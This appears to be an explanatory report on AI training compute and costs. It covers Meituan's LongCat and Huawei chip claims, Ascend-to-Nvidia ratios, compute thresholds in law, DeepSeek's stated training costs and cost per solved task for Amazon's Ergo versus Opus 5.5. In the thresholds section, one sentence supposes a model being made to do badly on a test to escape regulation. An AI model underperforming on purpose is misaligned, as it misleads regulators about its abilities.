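### Which chip, and what nobody outside can check

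Meituan has not named its chip supplier. Shen found a strong clue in a company post that mentions the Huawei Collective Communication Library, the software Huawei chips use to exchange data. Statements from chipmakers are less useful. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all quickly confirmed that their hardware "supports" LongCat. This means the finished model can run on their chips, but it isn't evidence that all three helped train it.

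Meituan said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory had become the main bottleneck. Cunningham uses this to rule out Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, with at least 112. The older 910B has 64 gigabytes, so it fits.

The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the 910C has two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that many people identified the chip as the 910C, partly because the 910C has 64 gigabytes of memory per die. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, its remark fits the 910C too. The 50,000 "chips" would then be 25,000 packages with about the same total speed as 50,000 910Bs, and the estimate of 33 days would hardly change. If Meituan had 50,000 complete 910Cs, the cluster would be about twice as fast, and the run would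 have taken about 17 days at the same efficiency. Since the reported training time was more than a month, the chips would have had to spend much more of their time idle.

Outsiders cannot check other parts of the account. Meituan says that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, and that it cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilisation by a factor of 1.5. It gave no starting figures, so failures could have fallen from 100 a day to under 30, or from ten to under three. Cunningham notes that Meituan did not disclose the exact duration, the utilisation it achieved or the time lost to recovery. A commentary repeats a utilisation figure of "over 30%" from a Chinese article, but nobody has verified it.

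Since Meituan released the model's weights, anyone can count its parameters, but the weights don't show how many tokens or which chips Meituan used to train it. To confirm these details, an auditor would need the training logs and access to the data centre, and perhaps the purchase records.

### Traps in hardware figures

The accuracy of the second estimate depends on the peak speed used, and chipmakers publish several peak speeds for the same chip. This is partly because storing numbers with fewer bits makes them less precise but lets the chip do more operations per second. Common formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2 petaFLOP per second (2 × 10¹⁵) in FP4. Nvidia's 2022 H100 also reaches about 2 petaFLOP per second, but in FP8. A reader who overlooks the format would think the chips equally fast. In FP8, the Ascend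 950 reaches only 1 petaFLOP per second, half the H100's speed.

The number format also has to be one the training run could use. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which the Ascend 910C does not support directly. A high FP8 speed for another Huawei chip would therefore be irrelevant to a training run on 910Cs.

Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which assume that the chip can skip part of the calculation because many of the numbers are zero. They are typically twice the "dense" speeds, which count every operation. Most training uses dense calculations, so using the sparse figure would double the estimate. This sparsity is unrelated to the design of models such as LongCat, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The first estimate already accounts for that design by counting only active parameters.

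Delivered speed is lower still, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips. At Huawei's 30% utilisation, a chip uses less than a third of its theoretical capacity on the model. Epoch AI expects the real gap between Huawei and Nvidia chips to be wider than the gap in their specifications, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier.

Chip counts can be misleading unless they are adjusted for speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026 (1.5 million against 5.9 million), but that these will provide less than 4% as much computing power (the equivalent of 880,000 H100s against 23 million). A company may also reserve many of its chips for customers or experiments rather than use them all for one model. National totals are an even poorer guide to the computing power available to train one model,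 because chips from different makers use different software and data formats. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several brands of chip.

### Four Ascend chips for one Nvidia chip

In July 2026, someone leaked a transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. Many people repeated the four-to-one ratio as a general rule.

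Cunningham tested it by comparing Huawei chips, mainly the Ascend 950DT, with Nvidia's GB300 and found that the ratio depends on the job. The last column below applies his ratios to the 16,000 chips.

| What the comparison covers | Ascend chips per Nvidia chip | Nvidia equivalent of 16,000 Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | About 8,000 |
| Raw speed, and answering users | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
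| Training the largest models | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

The ratios differ because answering users and training models are limited by different parts of the chip. To answer a user, a chip repeatedly reads the model's active parameters from memory and does fairly little arithmetic each time. Its speed therefore often depends on how fast it can read memory, where Huawei is only a factor of two behind. In training, the chip uses the same parameters for many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits its speed. All the chips in the cluster must also constantly exchange updates, and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others.

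Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for planning how many chips DeepSeek needs to serve its users, but too favourable to Huawei for training. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model like Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in about five.

Most of these ratios come from Cunningham's model of the hardware, not from tests of both chips on the same task. His serving comparison uses an estimate for Huawei but a measured result for Nvidia, and the Nvidia test used faster settings, shorter prompts and software written for Nvidia chips. The exact numbers could change, but the large difference between serving and training has a clear physical cause.

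*The Delivery* uses a performance ratio measured on inference to estimate training compute. It states that 50,000 Ascend 910Cs at 60% of an H100's performance equal 30,000 H100s, and that this was enough to train LongCat. The 60% comes from a DeepSeek inference test, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports. If Meituan used 910B-class chips with a third of an H100's speed, the cluster equals about 17,000 H100s on paper. The training run is feasible with either figure, but if the lower one is right, a forecast based on 30,000 would greatly overestimate what the cluster could do next.

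### What "trained on Huawei chips" can mean

A statement that a company trained a model on certain chips can refer to any of several stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text, comes first and usually requires the most computation. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Serving, or inference, involves no training, but headlines often conflate the two.

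The distinction between pre-training and reinforcement learning matters for hardware claims because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. This is the same work as serving a model, which Huawei's chips do relatively well, and separate groups of chips can do it without constant communication. A company could therefore truthfully say that it used Huawei chips in training even if it did all the pre-training on Nvidia chips.

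DeepSeek V4 is the best-known example. When DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, it said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify the stage in its statement. Shen, however, reported that DeepSeek had used domestic chips only for inference.

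DeepSeek's technical report describes a method that lets chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, which DeepSeek says it tested on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The method made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong alternative, and jobs such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times as fast. This shows that DeepSeek did serious engineering work on Huawei chips, but not which chips it used to pre-train V4, since a company may test software on hardware that it doesn't use for the main run.

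A separate claim concerns post-training by a team led by Huawei, not by DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware reports that the team took the released V4-Pro and trained it further on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all of its parameters. The Shenzhen city government made the claim without giving benchmark results, a duration or a measure of efficiency. If the claim is accurate, the chips can update a model of this size, but pre-training one from scratch is a much larger job. According to an earlier report, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, failed to complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia.

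The evidence that V4 is served on Huawei chips is therefore good. For post-training, Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly handle much of the work, and the Reuters report suggests that they handled some of it. The two press accounts could both be right if Shen's source counted only pre-training as training. None of this evidence indicates that V4 was pre-trained on Huawei hardware, and Cunningham believes that DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

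LongCat is different because Meituan explicitly claims to have used domestic chips for pre-training as well as for serving. The two models are almost the same size and took almost the same compute to train, so readers could easily mistake a hardware claim about one for evidence about the other.

### What compute says about ability

Developers have built better models mainly by using more compute, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is still the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. But a model's training compute predicts its ability only roughly. The formula gives these pre-training compute totals for four recent Chinese models.

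| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

Cunningham gives a slightly higher figure for K3, 2.4 × 10²⁵. He also reports that independent benchmarks place LongCat below the leading systems, near smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while some Western commentators have called K3 frontier-class. That ordering fits the compute figures.

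The two DeepSeek models fit less well. V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute and was initially weaker on difficult agent tasks. At the end of July, DeepSeek released a new version of Flash with the same architecture and size but more post-training. DeepSeek says the new version substantially outperforms the April preview of V4-Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. These are the developer's own results on selected tests, and Pro would presumably benefit from more post-training too. Still, they suggest that extra post-training can outweigh a fourfold difference in pre-training compute for some kinds of work.

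Better algorithms also weaken the link between compute and capability. In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks, although it uses only about a third as many parameters per token. Epoch AI doubts that such improvements let a company overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because richer rivals can adopt them too. Richer companies can also run more of the experiments that lead to new methods. Compute is therefore a better guide to differences between companies at one time than between models from different years.

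Developers can save more compute by training on another model's outputs, often called distillation. Epoch describes experiments in which smaller models learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5% and a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for this kind of training. By the formula, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch estimates for R1. The student's own pre-training took far more than that, but the last and most valuable part of its training depended on compute that another developer had paid for.

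How much compute distillation seems to save depends on the test. A student model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH, an older set of competition problems, not far below R1's 97.3%. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 28.9% against R1's 79.8%, so judging by MATH alone would greatly exaggerate the saving. Epoch tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

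Epoch also doubts that imitation can replace large reinforcement-learning runs. The pre-training formula doesn't count the compute used in these runs, but a similar formula can. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes another 6. If LongCat generated a trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and learned from all of them, this would add 8 × (48 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 4% of its pre-training total. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in pre-training. Companies rarely disclose how many tokens they generate, so total compute becomes harder to estimate as reinforcement learning grows.

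Training compute is even harder to estimate for the leading closed models, because their developers usually publish neither the active parameters nor the training tokens. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's o1, R1's main rival at the time, took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but calls this a "speculative guesstimate". It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. If the estimate is right, R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. More compute also doesn't guarantee the best model. Epoch considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size.

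### Compute thresholds in law

Some rules nevertheless use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places additional duties on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

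The table of Chinese models shows that compute thresholds track ability only loosely. LongCat is just above the EU threshold and V4-Pro just below it, but the 4% gap between them is smaller than the likely error in either estimate. LongCat would also fall below the threshold if it had been trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of 35 trillion. The EU counts all training compute, so including post-training might put V4-Pro above the threshold. V4-Flash is far below both the EU and US thresholds, although its July version beats the V4-Pro preview on some agent tests. Kimi K3 used about a quarter of the US threshold.

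A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to a different level of ability each year. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after a little over three years a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP and stay below the threshold. Growing budgets would also put many ordinary models above the threshold, including some no longer close to the frontier. And a model's abilities can change after training while its training compute stays the same, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses showed.

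A relative definition avoids some of this. According to Cunningham, Epoch AI counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. That works well for research, but a law based on it would be hard to follow because a developer wouldn't know whether it applied without knowing how much compute its rivals had used. Also, a dangerous ability doesn't become safe just because ten newer models have used more compute.

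The case for keeping a fixed threshold is that regulators need a first filter, and compute has practical advantages over the alternatives. A developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas benchmarks require a trained model. Compute is also harder to manipulate. A company could make its model do badly on a test to escape regulation, but training with less compute usually makes the model less capable. Outsiders can roughly check the declared figure with the two estimates above. Since large runs are expensive, a high threshold spares most small developers from any paperwork.

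These advantages justify using a threshold to decide which models to examine, but not to decide which are dangerous. A developer whose model is just above the threshold should be able to show through tests that it is unremarkable. Regulators also need a way to examine models below the threshold, especially those trained with extensive reinforcement learning or on the outputs of a much larger model, because the pre-training total leaves out much of the compute behind their abilities.

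## Accounts: what a stated training cost covers

To turn chip-hours into a dollar cost, a company has to choose a price per hour and decide which work to count. The best-known example is the "$6 million" that DeepSeek reportedly spent on DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024. The company's own documents give the basis for that figure and list what it leaves out.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

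The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the hours DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips spent on each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

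The price is an assumption, so the chip-hours are what to test. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second over the pre-training hours. Epoch AI puts the H800's peak speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 8-bit format DeepSeek used, so utilisation was about 23%. At peak speed throughout, pre-training would have taken about 610,000 chip-hours.

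The stated hours are therefore physically plausible, and even a little high. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported them. It thought the better question was why the run had taken so many hours, and suggested that the chips lost time exchanging data. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to reach a similar total of about 2.5 million hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a much lower price per hour.

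DeepSeek also says the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to see whether it matters.) The post-training cost, only $10,000 for 5,000 GPU hours, has a less obvious omission. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of one of its R1 models, and the cost of making that model doesn't appear to be included.

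### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying how much compute it had used. It published the cost in September, alongside the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the breakdown. DeepSeek first used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It then used 5,000 chip-hours to create training examples and ran the 512 chips for another 80 hours to train R1 itself. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

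The $294,000 covers only the additional training that turned V3's base model into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly notes that this comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also excludes earlier experiments that DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

Before DeepSeek disclosed the hours, Epoch AI estimated the cost of R1's additional training at about $1 million, more than three times the published figure. Epoch had to guess how many questions and answers DeepSeek used in each training step, and warned that this guess was the largest source of uncertainty.

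### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. They called the $6 million figure "wrong" as the cost of V3 and compared using it that way to quoting one item in a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

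SemiAnalysis's estimate is a fair reason to criticize headlines that presented $6 million as the full cost of developing V3, but it doesn't refute DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek calculated the cost of renting chips for one training run. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of buying and operating all the servers that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two companies also use those servers for other research, answering users and financial trading.

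Both sets of figures can be true. SemiAnalysis believed that about 10,000 of the chips were H800s. Running continuously, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and V3's training used about 3% of that.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is much less certain than the calculation for V3. It is based on DeepSeek having access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a count that Patel and colleagues introduce with "we believe". They refer readers to a model that SemiAnalysis sells for the details. The public part of the post gives no margin of error, and its text doesn't specify how many years of operation the $944 million covers. Patel and colleagues express confidence only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The $1.6 billion is best treated as an informed order-of-magnitude estimate.

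They also suggested that DeepSeek had kept R1's compute secret because the number would reveal more chips than its public story implied. The later disclosure of 512 chips doesn't support this, since that is a quarter of the 2,048 DeepSeek used for V3. But the disclosure leaves out most experiments, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek had few chips either. Company accounts would be better evidence. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in August that DeepSeek was preparing for a possible stock-market listing. A prospectus could show how much the company has spent on hardware.

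### The ladder of training costs

The cost of a model depends on how much of the work behind it one counts. The possible answers form a ladder.

| Level | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chip time for the run that produced the released model | DeepSeek-V3: $5.6 million |
| All research compute | Also experiments, failed runs, generated training data and unreleased models | OpenAI in 2024: about $5 billion |
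| Staff and data | Also researchers' pay and the cost of obtaining and cleaning data | DeepSeek: about 150 employees in early 2025 |
| Hardware purchased | The full price of servers, which a company uses for many models | DeepSeek and High-Flyer: about $1.6 billion |
| Whole company | Also serving customers, sales and administration | OpenAI in 2025: $34 billion |

Companies rarely publish what they spend on staff and data for one model, but this can exceed the cost of the final run. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 and mention reported offers of more than $1.3 million for promising candidates. Even at an average of $100,000 per employee, annual pay would total $15 million, nearly three times the stated cost of V3.

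Adding the levels together can count some chips twice, because research compute and purchased hardware are often two ways of accounting for the same chips.

Whole-company figures are the furthest from the cost of any one model. The $34 billion figure for OpenAI comes from an audited statement that a journalist made public, not from an official filing. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of it went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Together, the two figures imply operating costs of more than $12 billion.

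Commitments to future spending are not part of what an existing model cost to train. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company has agreed to spend that money on future capacity, and no existing model cost anywhere near that much.

### How much of the research compute goes to the final run

The final training run usually accounts for a small part of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of it going to the final runs of the models it released. The total comes from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter. It also depends on Epoch's guess about how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

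The estimate for the final runs is even rougher. For the largest model, GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. The final runs' share of the spending at OpenAI could therefore differ considerably from 10%, but it would still be less than half.

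Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published firmer totals for research compute spending in their stock-market prospectuses. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these totals and estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' published details.

| Company | Research compute over 12 months | Estimated share for final runs |
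|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Much of the gap between MiniMax's share and the others comes from an uncertain estimate for its Hailuo video models. Excluding those models' final runs lowers the share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. MiniMax's higher share might also mean that a company behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some experiments. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed total covers rented computing but not research on its own hardware. Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the money.

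If DeepSeek had a similar ratio, V3's $5.576 million would correspond to between $25 million and $58 million of research compute. Nobody outside the company knows its ratio, so this range gives only a rough sense of scale. Including experiments might raise the cost of V3 to tens of millions of dollars, but nothing in this evidence suggests it would reach $1.6 billion.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. These newer figures don't separate final training runs from experiments, so they can't confirm or update the 10% figure. Regular disclosure might make that possible. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public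 should be able to see how AI companies allocate their compute.

The cost of the final training run can fall while the total cost of development rises. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its development overall. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

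### Renting and owning

DeepSeek priced V3 as if it had rented the chips, but Patel and colleagues say that the company mostly runs its own data centres. An owner pays for the hardware in advance and then for electricity, repairs and staff. Accountants find the cost of one run by spreading the purchase price over the hardware's useful life, a method called amortisation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses amortisation to estimate hardware costs and adds the cost of energy and research staff, whereas an earlier estimate for Stanford's AI Index relied on cloud rental prices.

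As a simplified example, suppose one chip and its share of the server cost $30,000, last four years and cost $5,000 a year to operate, for a total of $50,000. That is $1.43 per hour of use if the chip is always busy and $2.85 if it is busy half the time, so owning is cheaper than renting at $2 per hour only in the first case.

With these assumptions, V3's run has three defensible costs. Renting the chips would cost $5.6 million. An owner who keeps them constantly busy would count about $4.0 million as the run's share of the total. A company that had no chips and couldn't rent any would have to spend $61 million on 2,048 of them before starting, and would still own them after the run, which took less than two months.

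The rental price also varies. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses prices of $2.49 and $2.69 an hour for H100s from one cloud provider in April 2026. At those prices, training V3 would cost $6.9 million to $7.5 million, although the H100 is a somewhat better chip than the H800. Epoch's range of $1.50 to $3 gives $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The choice of price can therefore double the estimated cost of a run, but it can't explain the difference between $6 million and hundreds of millions.

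### Comparing one company's run with another's budget

Many comparisons set one company's final training run against another's total spending. Comparing OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024 with the $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3's final run makes DeepSeek look about 900 times as efficient. Counting only OpenAI's final runs reduces the ratio to about 90, and those runs produced several models.

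Comparing single models gives a much smaller ratio. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million H800 hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with similar or worse performance. V3 needed about one-eleventh of the chip time, which is still an impressive saving. This is clearly because Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3.

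OpenAI can look extremely cheap or extremely expensive, depending on which costs are counted. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. At $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is less than the stated cost of V3, yet OpenAI's research compute budget is in the billions.

Coverage of R1 made the mismatch worse. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasted the figure with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That compares the cost of an extra training stage with the cost of creating whole models. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the R1 figure with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2024 prediction that building a model could one day cost $100 billion.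 The cost of one stage in 2025 isn't evidence against a forecast about the full cost of much larger models.

Developers sometimes decline to confirm a reported training cost. In November 2025, CNBC reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model newly released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had cost $4.6 million to train. Willison noted that the figure came from a single unnamed source. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this "is not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments were a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

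Yang did not confirm the sum or give another. At $2 an hour, $4.6 million would pay for 2.3 million chip-hours, slightly less than V3's total, so the sum is plausible for a final run. But without the hours, the hourly price or the stages covered, nobody can tell whether it includes the base model or how it compares with V3's cost. The figure is therefore not usable evidence that Moonshot develops models more cheaply than its rivals.

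### What a cost claim must state

For a cost to be comparable with another company's, the developer needs to state at least the following.

- **The work covered.** This means the exact model and training stages, and whether the total includes failed runs, experiments, staff and data.
- **The starting point.** If the developer began with an existing model or trained on another model's outputs, it should name that model and say whether its cost is included.
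- **The chip-hours and type of chip.** These let outsiders check the claim physically and apply the same price to every model.
- **The price per hour and its basis.** The developer should say whether it paid rent, assumed a rental price or spread the cost of its own hardware over time.
- **The period, for any company-wide total.** You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for a single quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023.

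Few developers provide all of this. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists chip-hours but no price for the Swiss model Apertus-70B, and a chip count but no hours for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. For MiniMax-M1, it gives a cost of $0.53 million that covers only reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report on V3 comes close to meeting the standard. Its main omission is the cost of the R1-series model used in post-training.

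The invented company that trained its model "for $5 million" could meet the standard in two sentences: "We trained the model from scratch, without using another model's outputs, in 2.5 million H800 hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The resulting $5 million covers only the final training run, not failed runs, experiments, staff or data."

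## Measured running costs: the price of a correct result

A developer pays to train a model once, but running it costs money on every task. Announcements usually give this running cost as a price per million tokens. A buyer comparing two models needs the cost per solved task, which is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per correct result. Suppose Model X costs $2 per million tokens and Model Y costs $10. If X uses 500,000 tokens on a typical task and Y uses 50,000, an attempt costs $1.00 with X and $0.50 with Y. If X solves half of its tasks and Y solves 80%, a solved task costs $2.00 with X, more than three times the roughly $0.63 it costs with Y.

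Users can't see all the tokens they pay for. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien had Claude Opus 5.5 and Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026 with downloadable weights, each turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo used 23% more output tokens than Claude for a result that was 10% shorter, because the count includes reasoning, which providers charge for even when they don't show it. In one step, Bien paid for 4,749 output tokens and saw about 300.

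The evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures what it costs to run the same set of tests on different models. The Decoder reported its results for three models from late 2025: $662 for Amazon's Nova 2.0 Pro, $817 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* now gives an average cost per task. That average covers every task attempted, including those the model failed, so a reader has to divide it by the share of tasks solved to get the cost of a correct result.

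### Amazon's comparison of Ergo and Opus 5.5

Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks in AI SWE, its internal software-engineering test, at an average cost of $1.41 per task. Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division says Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus, which implies about $14.10 per task for Opus.

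Counting failures narrows the cost gap between Ergo and Opus. Opus cost $14.10 per attempt and Ergo $1.41, a tenfold difference, but Opus solved 85.3% of tasks and Ergo 65.4%. A solved task therefore cost $16.53 with Opus and $2.16 with Ergo, a little over 7.6 times as much with Opus. Counting failures widens Ergo's advantage over the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 58.6% of tasks at $1.58 per attempt. Ergo was 11% cheaper per attempt and 20% cheaper per solved task.

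The Rundown AI advises buyers to count the cost of retries and human review as well. If each attempt costs *c* to run and *r* to review, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the cost per accepted result is (*c* + *r*)/*p*. The table applies this formula to Amazon's figures, using two invented review costs and assuming that the reviewer catches every failure.

| What the cost includes | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Opus cost divided by Ergo cost |
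|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $1.41 | $14.10 | 10 |
| One solved task | $2.16 | $16.53 | 7.7 |
| One solved task, with a $20 review of each attempt | $32.74 | $39.98 | 1.2 |
| One solved task, with a $60 review of each attempt | $93.90 | $86.87 | 0.9 |

The models cost the same when a review costs about $40. Above that, Opus is cheaper because reviewers spend less time on its failed attempts. For work that an engineer has to read carefully, the pass rate can matter more than the model's price.

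These ratios also count all solved tasks equally, but a company that needs a particular bug fixed can't use the solution to an easier one. Out of every 100 tasks, Opus solves about 20 more than Ergo and costs $1,269 more, or about $64 for each additional solution. Ergo plus a person is cheaper if the person can do those additional tasks for less than $64 each. Opus is worth its price if a person would cost more or nobody is available.

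A company could also try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. That would cost about $629, with $141 for Ergo and $488 for Opus. If Opus can solve everything that Ergo solves, the pair would solve as many tasks as Opus alone for 45% of the cost. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the tasks Ergo fails are harder than average and likely to take more tokens, and someone has to check which attempts failed.

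Another option is to run Ergo again, but Amazon's averages don't show whether that would help. If every attempt had an independent 65.4% chance of success, Ergo would solve 96% of the tasks within three attempts, but if it always fails on the same third of them, more attempts would only add cost.

Amazon wrote the test, ran it and sells the model that the comparison favours. It also sells access to Opus, so it earns money either way. Amazon says it kept the test data out of Ergo's training, which reduces the risk of contamination, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks. The result also depends on the test. Ergo scores slightly higher than Opus on the public coding benchmark DeepSWE (74.2% against 71.3%) and far lower on Amazon's own set of very long tasks (20.5% against 60.1%). If Ergo's attempts also cost a tenth as much as Opus's on those tests, Opus would cost about 10.4 times as much per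 solved task on DeepSWE but only 3.4 times as much on the long tasks.

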